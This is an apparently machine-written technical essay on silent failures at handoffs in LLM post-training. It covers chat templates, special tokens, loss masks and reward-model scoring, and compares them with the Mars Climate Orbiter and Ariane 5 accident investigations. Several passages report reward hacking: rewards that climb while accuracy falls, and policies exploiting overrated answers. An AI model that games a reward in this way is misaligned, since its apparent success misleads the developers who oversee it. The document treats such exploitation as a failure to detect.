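# Failures at the boundaries between fine-tuning, reward modeling and policy optimization

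## The three training stages and what each passes to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In the first phase, pretraining, its developers train it to predict the next piece across a very large body of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. In an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, when prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produced the right name and then ran on into old news items and a remark about the calendar for 2009. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. OpenAI set the usual pattern for post-training with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

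In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reward modeling, a second model learns from human comparisons of responses to give any response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning (RL), the first model generates responses, and an optimizer adjusts it toward the ones that score well. Each stage has its own measure of success, but a model can do well on all of them and still behave wrongly if one stage's output doesn't mean what another stage's design assumes.

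### Tokens and chat templates

Models work on integers, so a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each with its token ID, an integer from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabularies can differ even within one family of models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the five larger models have 250,624 vocabulary entries and the smallest has 64,256. The same document becomes a longer sequence for the smallest model, so its developers increased the context length in one training stage from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens to compensate. A chat template turns a list of messages into one string, with markers for who is speaking and where each turn ends. These markers are also tokens, and the model learns their meaning only from training, so a stage that formats conversations differently gives it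 unfamiliar input.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT keeps the objective of pretraining, next-token prediction, and changes the data to conversations with good responses. Usually only the response tokens count toward the loss. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, writes the loss with a mask m_t:

L_SFT(θ) = −Σ_t m_t · log π_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here π_θ is the model with weights θ, and x_t is the token at position t. The mask is 1 for tokens in the assistant's response and 0 for the user's instruction and text returned by a tool. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example response. *GLM-5* (2026) kept agent transcripts that contain mistakes but masked out the mistaken parts, so that the model would learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

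SFT ends with a checkpoint, a saved set of weights. The checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out examples may not be the best one to pass to the later stages. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes over the data, although the held-out loss was already getting worse after the first. Longer training raised both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so OpenAI picked the final checkpoint by its reward-model score.

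### The reward model

To train a reward model, developers sample several responses to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links those choices to scores. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimizes

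L_RM = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

averaged over the comparisons in which people preferred y_w. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the target was itself noisy.

The reward model typically starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss depends only on differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that shifting the scores by any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the objective below. OpenAI had to choose a zero, so it shifted the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

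### What policy optimization aims at

In the third stage the language model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses. The optimizer looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over the prompts and the policy's own responses. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of an earlier model, which in the original recipe is the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

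This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one line. For a given prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π_θ equals π*.

The best policy reweights the reference policy, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, to which the reference policy gives 10% and 90%, and the reward model scores the rarer answer one point higher. The best policy gives the rarer answer a probability of about 45% when β is 0.5 and more than 99.9% when β is 0.1.

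In this formula, an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, whatever its score. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is meaningful only for a particular scale of scores. A point that the reward model awarded by mistake has the same effect on a response's probability as a point the response deserved, so an optimizer that works perfectly will amplify both.

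### How the optimizer gets there

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, so practical methods work from samples. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) for robotics and games. PPO makes several updates from each batch of samples. For each token, it computes an importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. It multiplies this ratio by an advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than expected. The ratio starts at 1, and PPO clips it so that pushing it beyond a band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, does not improve the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0, while the version with no clipping or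 penalty averaged −0.39. PPO updates the policy in the ratio's denominator with every batch, while the reference policy π_ref, which is easily confused with it, stays fixed for much longer.

PPO uses an extra network, the value model, to estimate advantages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and every token in a wrong one about −0.6. When all eight earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal from the reward.

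Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has no separate reward model. It rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward as β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, then substitutes this into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the prompt term cancels. DPO then trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no sampling during training, but it still needs probabilities from the right reference policy.

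Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a verifier, usually a program that checks an answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes it as the same KL-penalized objective with a reward of 0 or 1. Some pipelines use only verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with a programmatic check for every training prompt, and reports choosing RLVR partly to avoid a reward model whose noise could dominate the training signal.

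Developers now more often run verifiers alongside learned reward models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single RL stage at NVIDIA that sends each sample to the verifier or reward model for its task. A C++ solution, for instance, earns 1 if it compiles and passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The general RL stage of *GLM-5* combines fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models acting as judges. Its developers found the rules precise but narrow, the scoring models steady but easier for the policy to exploit, and the judges harder to exploit but noisier. They also dropped the KL penalty from their reasoning RL to speed up improvement. Other developers keep the penalty, but its strength, β, varies widely. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *CogEvol* (2026), a project that trains models to generate slides and interactive pages for students.

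### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose this prompt goes through all three stages. A labeler writes a good answer, a program wraps the prompt and answer in the chat template, the tokenizer converts the string into token IDs, and SFT trains on the answer's IDs. This stage passes on a checkpoint, along with the tokenizer and the template, which later programs have to apply in the same way.

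The fine-tuned model then writes several more answers to the prompt, labelers rank them, and the reward model learns from the ranking. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its SFT models and only some from models already trained with RL, so the reward model was trained on relatively little of the kind of text it would later score.

During RL, a sampling engine, a program built for fast text generation, loads the current weights and generates an answer, called a rollout. It passes on the token IDs and each token's log-probability. The reward model scores the answer, and the reference policy computes log-probabilities for the same tokens, which are used to calculate the KL penalty. The trainer, a separate program with its own copy of the weights, recomputes the policy's log-probabilities, forms the importance ratios, updates the weights and sends them back to the sampling engine. PPO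 keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, reference, reward and value models (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

Answers from an RL-trained model may later become fine-tuning data. To train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its developers had an RL-trained checkpoint generate candidate answers, kept the best, and mixed in other material to make about 800,000 examples. They fine-tuned on these examples before a second round of RL.

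A handoff is a point where one training stage or program passes weights, text, tokens, scores or probabilities to another. The prompt about careers met seven kinds:

| What passes | From | To | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A finished stage | The next stage, the reward model, the reference policy | These are the intended weights, and a sound place to start |
| Tokenizer and chat template | SFT | Every later program | The same conversation gives the same token IDs |
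| Sampled outputs for labeling | The policy at that time | Labelers, then the reward model | They resemble the outputs that the reward model will score later |
| Scores | Reward model or verifier | Optimizer | A higher number means a better response, on the scale that β presupposes |
| Reference log-probabilities | Reference policy | KL penalty or DPO loss | They come from the intended model and cover the same tokens |
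| Sampler log-probabilities | Sampling engine | Trainer | The trainer would get the same values from the same weights |
| Rollouts reused as data | A policy after RL | A later round of SFT | What earned reward is worth imitating |

Current pipelines have many more handoffs than this, because few of them run the three stages once and in order. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, the developers trained five specialist models by RL from the same checkpoint, merged their weights into one model, and only then applied SFT, partly because the merged model struggled with unfamiliar formats for agent tasks. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA reused the reward model from the Nemotron 3 Ultra pipeline. Developers do try to prevent some mismatches between stages. For a financial-research task in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, they deliberately gave the model the same search and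 document tools in data generation, SFT, RL and evaluation.

### Silent failure

Some faults at a handoff stop the run at once, such as a weight matrix of the wrong size that will not load. The damaging ones are silent failures, which raise no error and leave the usual training curves looking normal. Handoffs are prone to silent failures because those curves mostly measure a stage against the inputs it was given. SFT loss falls on wrongly formatted conversations much as it does on correct ones, and the reward curve in RL plots scores from the reward model, which may itself be at fault.

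*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of RL runs on one or a few processors, reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Judged by reward alone, the run would have looked successful. A separate accuracy test exposes this failure, but the test also depends on a handoff, because a program has to supply its prompts. In *CogEvol*, an early bug in the evaluation program sent the model the system template instead of the user's requested topic, which inflated the apparent gains from RL. The developers now check directly that outputs follow the request by confirming that 500 requests produce 500 different titles.

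## What accident investigations found about failures between components

Engineers encountered silent failures between components long before language models existed. Aerospace has some of the best public records because the loss of a spacecraft or rocket usually leads to an official inquiry. No part broke on the Mars Climate Orbiter or the first Ariane 5 rocket, and investigators traced how a single faulty number produced by a program led to the loss of each mission.

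### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, in December 1998 and lost it on September 23, 1999, minutes after it fired its engine to enter Mars orbit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the root cause was in a program on the ground called SM_FORCES ("small forces").

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pressed unevenly on its asymmetrical solar array, so the wheels built up momentum, and small thrusters fired periodically to remove it. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path. After each firing, the spacecraft sent data to Earth, where the SM_FORCES software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used that file to model the trajectory.

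The interface specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit, but SM_FORCES wrote impulses in pound-force seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the values as newton-seconds, underestimated the impulse of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft's onboard software did the same calculation in the correct unit.

The files also had format errors and wrong orientation data, which kept the navigators from using them for four months. During that time, the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, emailed the times of the firings, and the navigators estimated the effects themselves. Engineers fixed the format by April 1999, but the unit error remained because the values were still valid numbers. Within a week, though, the navigators could see that the files understated the effect of the firings.

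The navigators did not find out why, partly because the error was hard to observe. They tracked the craft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion toward or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. The navigators also knew too little about the spacecraft. The team had joined shortly before launch, had taken no part in testing the ground software, and assumed that the orbiter closely resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier craft with symmetrical solar arrays. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the orbiter every day to cancel momentum buildup, then dropped the plan without telling them. The navigators learned only long after launch that the spacecraft was sending its own figures for the velocity changes. Comparing against those figures early on might have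 exposed the wrong unit.

When the data conflicted, the team discussed the problem by email instead of filing it in the project's formal system for resolving anomalies. Trajectory estimates based only on Doppler data kept placing the path closer to Mars than the other estimates did, and nobody resolved the difference. The last course correction, on September 15, aimed for a closest approach of 226 km. Over the next week the estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before the engine burn it was as low as 110 km. The craft could survive an approach as low as about 80 km. Staff discussed an emergency maneuver, but they had not prepared one, and the automatic sequence on board left no time for it. After correcting the unit error, navigators put the true altitude at 57 km.

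The navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on September 27, four days after the loss, and the unit error was discovered two days later. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the SM_FORCES software from end to end.

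### Ariane 501

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and motion and sends these measurements to the main computer, which steers the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two identical units, one as a backup. Their software was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

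One part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a countdown interrupted in its last seconds could restart without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

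The alignment code calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. To keep the processor's workload under 80%, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three had physical limits or a wide safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the ignition sequence started, the value became too large for the 16-bit integer.

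The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error. The backup unit stopped first, and the active one stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. Because both units ran the same software and processed the same motion, the backup offered no protection against a design error. In a second misreading, the main computer treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, which destroyed the rocket.

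The supplier built the inertial unit to specification, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed the problem, but although they used much of the real equipment, they replaced the inertial units with software models. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. It dropped this plan in 1992, partly because the units were already considered qualified and partly because the test signals would have been too imprecise. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid, but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment for a new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on the actual trajectory and reproduced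 the failure.

### Accidents without a failed component

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, compared these two losses with three others. She found that in most cases the hardware and software worked as specified and their combined behavior caused the loss.

The Mars Polar Lander, the orbiter's companion mission, was probably lost because of a failure between components. Each landing leg had a sensor that signaled contact with the ground, and the software was supposed to cut the engines at touchdown. The sensors also normally gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the programmers, who worked from those requirements, made no allowance for it. The software most likely treated the false signal as a landing and shut the engines down 40 meters above the surface.

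Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that software fails differently from hardware. Hardware parts wear out at random, so reliability engineers estimate how often each one fails and add backups. Software does not wear out, and its errors are all design errors, which an identical backup would share. Software also lets engineers connect so many parts so tightly that nobody can foresee every interaction, and making each part more reliable does not address the unforeseen ones. Leveson therefore asks designers to set limits on the behavior of the whole system and enforce them. A passage from the book, quoted in *System safety* (2018), describes safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem".

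Ariane 501 fits this account almost perfectly. The orbiter fits less well because the SM_FORCES program broke a written rule about units, and checking that program against its specification would have exposed the error. Checking each component separately can catch a broken agreement, but not a condition that the agreement never mentioned, such as the lander's false signals.

Five accidents are also a small sample, and Leveson chose them because software was involved. Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, studied a broader sample of errors that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA probes, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related, meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. According to a 2017 summary of her paper, in about half of these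 (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) the software had a required function but performed it incorrectly. The rest were faulty interactions with other components, missing operations and wrong limits. Interfaces were therefore a major source of dangerous errors, but did not account for most of them. The interface errors came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, and seldom from misunderstandings within a team.

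Later evidence is consistent with hers. Steve Jolly of Lockheed Martin, writing for NASA in 2013, reported that most of the 130 root causes his team examined involved a poor understanding of a function or an interface, and few were coding errors. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) covers 55 aerospace software incidents, in which wrong output was far more common than no output.

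### Four patterns that recur in machine learning

Sculley, Holt, Golovin and colleagues at Google made a related argument about machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which describes the maintenance work that builds up around a trained model. Programmers ordinarily limit the effects of a change by putting firm boundaries between modules, but a trained model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one can alter how it uses the rest. They summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". They supported the argument with examples from experience and did not count failures, so the paper doesn't show how common the problems are.

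These examples and the accident reports suggest four patterns to look for in a training pipeline. One is a quantity whose meaning differs on the two sides of a handoff, as with the orbiter's impulse values and Ariane's diagnostic pattern. Sculley and colleagues warned against passing bare numbers between programs because a number such as 0.7 could be either a threshold or a weight. Rewards are also bare numbers, and a 2 may mean an excellent answer under one reward model and a mediocre one under another.

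Accidents also happen when reused software carries over an assumption that no longer holds. Ariane 4's developers correctly assumed that horizontal velocity would stay within limits, but the assumption was false for Ariane 5, which reused the code unchanged. Leveson describes a similar history behind the 1999 launch that left a Milstar satellite in a useless orbit. The project kept a filter on roll measurements in the rocket's software for "consistency", although the satellite's manufacturer had found it unnecessary. An engineer then entered a wrong constant for the filter, which reduced the roll data to zero.

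In machine learning, correcting one component can break another that depends on it. Sculley and colleagues described a model trained on a badly calibrated input. The model learns to compensate for the bad calibration, so its predictions get worse if another team fixes the input without warning. The same could happen in post-training if developers fix a fault in a chat template after SFT, since the checkpoint has already learned the faulty format.

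The third pattern is the lack of any test of the whole chain. Ariane's engineers tested at several levels, each meant to cover what the previous one could not, but no level covered the new trajectory. Testing of an RL run has similar gaps. The sampling engine can generate fluent text, the reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and the trainer can pass its unit tests, even though no one has followed a single conversation through all three. Developers can build end-to-end tests for training pipelines, but a test that replaces a component with a simplified substitute can miss a fault in the real one, as Ariane's simulations did.

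The last pattern is an anomaly that someone notices but nobody pursues. Leveson found it in the orbiter accident and two of her other cases. On the day of the Milstar launch, the software reported a roll rate of zero while the rocket was on the ground, although Earth's rotation should have produced a nonzero reading. Nobody had the job of checking that figure. Software problems put SOHO, a spacecraft for observing the Sun, into an emergency mode three months before controllers lost contact with it. Staff recommended a full review of the software and procedures but postponed it to do other work. Easterbrook (2005) summarized the lesson as "if it doesn't behave how you expect, it's not safe" in lecture slides on these accidents.

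That rule is easier to apply in hindsight, because operators see many odd readings that turn out to be harmless, while accident reports focus on the ones that weren't. The pattern also isn't universal. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found nothing in the launch preparations or countdown that was related to the failure. But the pattern does explain how the orbiter's unit error went uncorrected for five months after the first sign of trouble.

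### Limits of the comparison

The Mars Climate Orbiter's investigators could tell which program was wrong because a document specified newton-seconds. Learned components have no such document, since nobody has written down the correct score for, say, a piece of career advice. The nearest substitute is the judgment of human labelers, which is inconsistent, as it was for InstructGPT. If a reward model and a policy reflect different standards for a good answer, developers may have no specification that shows which one is wrong.

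Spacecraft specifications also had gaps, so this difference is partly one of degree. Missing requirements were involved in nearly half of the safety-related errors that Lutz attributed to trouble recognizing requirements. After the Ariane accident, supporters of Design by Contract, in which programmers state the conditions that each routine's inputs and outputs must meet, argued that it would probably have prevented the loss. Ken Garlington (1997) challenged that claim in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. The inquiry's findings give some grounds for doubt, because a written limit on horizontal velocity would have helped only if someone had compared it with the new trajectory. Still, Ariane's engineers could have written the limit as a single number, whereas no one can do that for the point where a reward model's scores stop being reliable.

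Errors in a learned component are also statistical. The orbiter's impulse values were all wrong by the same factor, so one bad entry was enough to prove the fault, and one multiplication would have corrected it. A reward model can work as well as its developers expect and still disagree with people on a quarter of comparisons. A single bad score therefore proves very little, and following Easterbrook's rule literally would stop every training run. Developers have to measure error rates instead, and a rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

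However, many handoffs do not depend on a learned judgment. Matching token IDs and log-probabilities between programs is an ordinary software problem with a definite right answer, and the lessons of the aerospace cases apply to it with little change. Developers can also stop a run, restore an earlier checkpoint and try again, which the orbiter's navigators could not do.

The comparison is weakest where a reward is involved, because optimization favors answers that the reward model overrates. The unit error did not make the orbiter's thrusters fire more often, and the integer overflow played no part in the choice of Ariane 5's trajectory. In RL, overrated answers can come to dominate the output even if they were rare at first. Suppose that all the answers to a prompt deserve the same score, but the reward model gives an extra point to a flawed kind of answer that the reference policy produces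 once in a thousand tries. Under the formula for the best policy, that kind of answer makes up less than 0.3% of the output when β is 1, but about 96% when β is 0.1.

A reward model with that flaw could score very well when tested on the reference policy's answers, because the mistake affects one in a thousand of them. That result would be accurate when developers ran the test, but it could become outdated as training changes the policy. Ariane 5's reused software met unfamiliar conditions because engineers had put it in a different rocket, whereas RL changes the reward model's inputs during the run, so developers have to repeat the test on answers from the current policy.

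## Chat templates and special tokens that differ between stages

Every program in a pipeline needs to apply the same chat template. The template is usually stored with the tokenizer as a short piece of code, but a program can ignore it, apply it on top of other formatting or set its options differently. The model then receives a string slightly different from those it was trained on, but still produces an answer.

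### One conversation under two templates

Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models fine-tuned from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind several widely used libraries for open models, gives the format that each one expects. Suppose a user writes "Hello, how are you?" and the assistant replies "I'm doing great." The two templates put different things around those words:

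| Place in the string | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Very start | Beginning-of-sequence token | Nothing |
| Before the user's words | Marker that opens an instruction, then a space | User marker, then a line break |
| After the user's words | Space, then a marker that closes the instruction | End-of-sequence token, then a line break |
| Before the reply | Nothing | Assistant marker, then a line break |
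| After the reply | End-of-sequence token | End-of-sequence token, then a line break |

Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers would make these models drastically worse, though it gives no figures.

SFT can teach either format. In an exercise from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a small base model at first rambles and writes malformed role markers, but after a few hundred training steps it gives short answers and stops. Problems arise when a later program uses a different format. A reward model trained on one format still returns a score for any other, with no sign that the input was unfamiliar. In RL, a wrong prompt format can lower the quality of the rollouts from the first step, and part of the training then goes into adapting the policy to that format.

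The marker that opens the assistant's turn is easy to leave out at sampling time, because SFT examples already contain it but a program has to append it to a prompt. Hugging Face notes that without the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. In an RL run, those continuations would become the rollouts, and the reward model would score them as replies.

A chat template can add a system prompt that the developer did not write. According to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page on the company's post-training library TRL, the template of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct inserts "You are a helpful assistant" when a conversation starts without a system message. A developer who types the role markers by hand will probably omit that sentence. If SFT used the template but the RL prompts were built by hand without the sentence, every rollout starts from a context that the model did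 not see in SFT. A reward model trained with the sentence and used without it has the same problem.

White space matters because tokenizers often attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word has one ID with the space and another without. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 experiment in training models to summarize Reddit posts. They ended every prompt directly after "TL;DR:" and began every summary with a space, because a space at the end of the prompt could cause odd generations. The RLHF Book's example chat template strips spaces from both ends of a message, while Qwen2's template keeps them. If the SFT code strips them and the reward model's code doesn't, the same message can reach the two models as different tokens.

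A program that applies a chat template and then tokenizes the result can produce two beginning-of-sequence tokens, because the template may add one and some tokenizers add one to any text they encode. Hugging Face says that duplicates hurt performance, and recommends formatting and tokenizing in a single call. If every example used to train an SFT or reward model has the doubled token, the correct single token later becomes the unfamiliar input. If only the trainer doubles the token during RL, the trainer and the sampling engine compute log-probabilities conditioned on different prefixes, which distorts the importance ratios before the first update.

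### The end-of-sequence token

A model stops generating when it produces the end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. In SFT, it learns to stop by predicting the end token that closes each example, a prediction that training code can easily omit by mistake.

Training programs process examples in batches, fill up the shorter ones with padding tokens, and mask the padding from the loss because it carries no information. When a base model has no separate padding token, a common shortcut is to give padding the same ID as the end token. For example, a program might extend a 30-token summary to 53 tokens by adding one end token and 22 padding tokens, all with the same ID. If it then masks every position with that ID, it masks the real end token too, so the loss covers the summary's tokens but not the prediction of the end token after them. The loss curve looks normal because 30 of the 31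 useful predictions still count.

Huang and colleagues advised against padding with the end-of-sequence token, warning that a model trained that way would often fail to stop writing. They gave padding its own token, and their final models learned to end their summaries. They report no run with a shared token for comparison, so their paper does not measure the effect. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, though, because masking the padding would also mask the end-of-sequence token, which would then contribute nothing to the loss.

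According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, TRL still uses the end token for padding if the tokenizer has no padding token. This is harmful when a program masks padding by token ID, but not when it masks by position, using the known length of each example.

A model can also fail to stop for reasons unrelated to padding. Some Qwen base models come with a chat template whose end-of-turn marker differs from the tokenizer's end-of-sequence token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells developers to set the end-of-sequence token to the end-of-turn marker. Otherwise the model may end its turn correctly but keep generating, because the sampling engine stops only at a different token. Truncation can also remove the end-of-sequence token from training examples. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example, so a longer one loses that token and the last part of the answer.

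The end token matters again in the reward model, which can output a score at every position but is trained on the score at only one. Huang and colleagues read the score at the end token, which they located by finding the first padding token and stepping back one position. For a summary ending "leave me alone?", their reward model gave 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark, −1.83 at "alone" and −3.93 at "me". Reading the score two positions early would therefore lower it by 2.48 points. A gap that large between two different responses would mean a predicted 92% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

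A shared padding ID causes such a shift because the first token with that ID is the end token itself, so stepping back by one lands on the question mark. This is harmless if the developers trained the reward model under the same rule, since it learned to score there, but it causes errors if reward-model training and RL follow different rules. A worse error is possible with templates such as Zephyr's, which also close the user's turns with the end token. A program that looks for the first end token would stop after the user's opening message and score the conversation before the assistant has replied.

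In the RL stage, Huang and colleagues let the policy generate 53 tokens and cut each summary at its end token. The reward model was trained only on the score at the end token, so a summary without one has no valid score. They gave these summaries a score of −1 instead, as they suspect OpenAI had done. This keeps meaningless scores out of the optimizer, but it discourages rambling only if −1 is lower than the scores that finished summaries receive. For one sample post, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters gave −3.4 to an SFT model's summary and −1.7 to the human-written reference, so a summary that never ended would have scored higher than either.

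### Loss masks that select the wrong tokens

Building the loss mask for SFT requires identifying which tokens are the assistant's. TRL relies on the template to mark where the assistant's output begins and ends. Most templates lack these marks as shipped, so TRL replaces the templates of well-known model families with patched versions. For other models, developers have to patch the template themselves.

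The position of the marks determines which tokens the model is trained to produce. In the patched template for the LFM2 models, the trained region excludes the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because a program always supplies it, but includes the end-of-turn token, because the model has to learn to produce it. A mask that ended at the last word of the reply would leave the end-of-turn token untrained, as a shared padding ID does. The original template for Cohere's second model family wrote this token in code shared by all roles, so TRL's developers had to move it into the assistant's part before they could mark it.

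By default, the format of the dataset determines whether TRL trains on the user's words. If the data has separate prompt and completion fields, TRL trains only on the completion. If it has a single list of messages, TRL trains on the whole conversation unless the developer switches on an option. The same dialogue can therefore train a model to write only the answers or to write the user's questions as well.

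When a conversation has several replies, developers can train on all of them or only on the last one, and The RLHF Book describes both conventions. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* warns that, for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, this training library trains only on the last reply and deletes the reasoning from all earlier ones. A conversation with five replies then gives the model only one to learn from, unless the developer splits it into five examples.

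The usual charts show little of this. TRL reports loss and token accuracy only for unmasked tokens, so a token that the mask wrongly excludes is missing from both metrics. Verma devotes a chapter to the problem, "The Masking Bug That Silently Kills SFT".

### Templates that drop or rewrite earlier turns

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before each answer, and in a long conversation that text fills the context. Qwen3's chat template therefore removes some of the earlier reasoning, a design that Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* recommends. As a side effect, adding a message can change the text before it.

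Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* uses the term "prefix-preserving" for a template that formats earlier messages identically whatever follows them. Qwen3's original template fails this test. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks for 2 × 3 and the model calls a multiplication tool. While the call is the last message, the template puts an empty reasoning block in front of it. Once the tool returns 6, the template leaves the block out. If a trainer formats the finished conversation from scratch, it computes log-probabilities for a sequence that the policy never produced. (Identical text can also turn into different tokens, which is a separate fault.)

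TRL's patched template for Qwen3 always includes the reasoning block, which makes the training data consistent. But if the finished model is served with the original template, earlier turns will lack the reasoning they had in training. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts open models, describes another solution in *thinking history*. GLM 5.1's official template can alter an earlier turn even with the setting that preserves old reasoning, so Fireworks AI splits each conversation into one training example per user turn and formats each as the model would have received it at that point. This keeps the original format but requires processing the early turns repeatedly. GLM 5.2's template does not rewrite earlier turns with that setting, so one example per conversation is enough.

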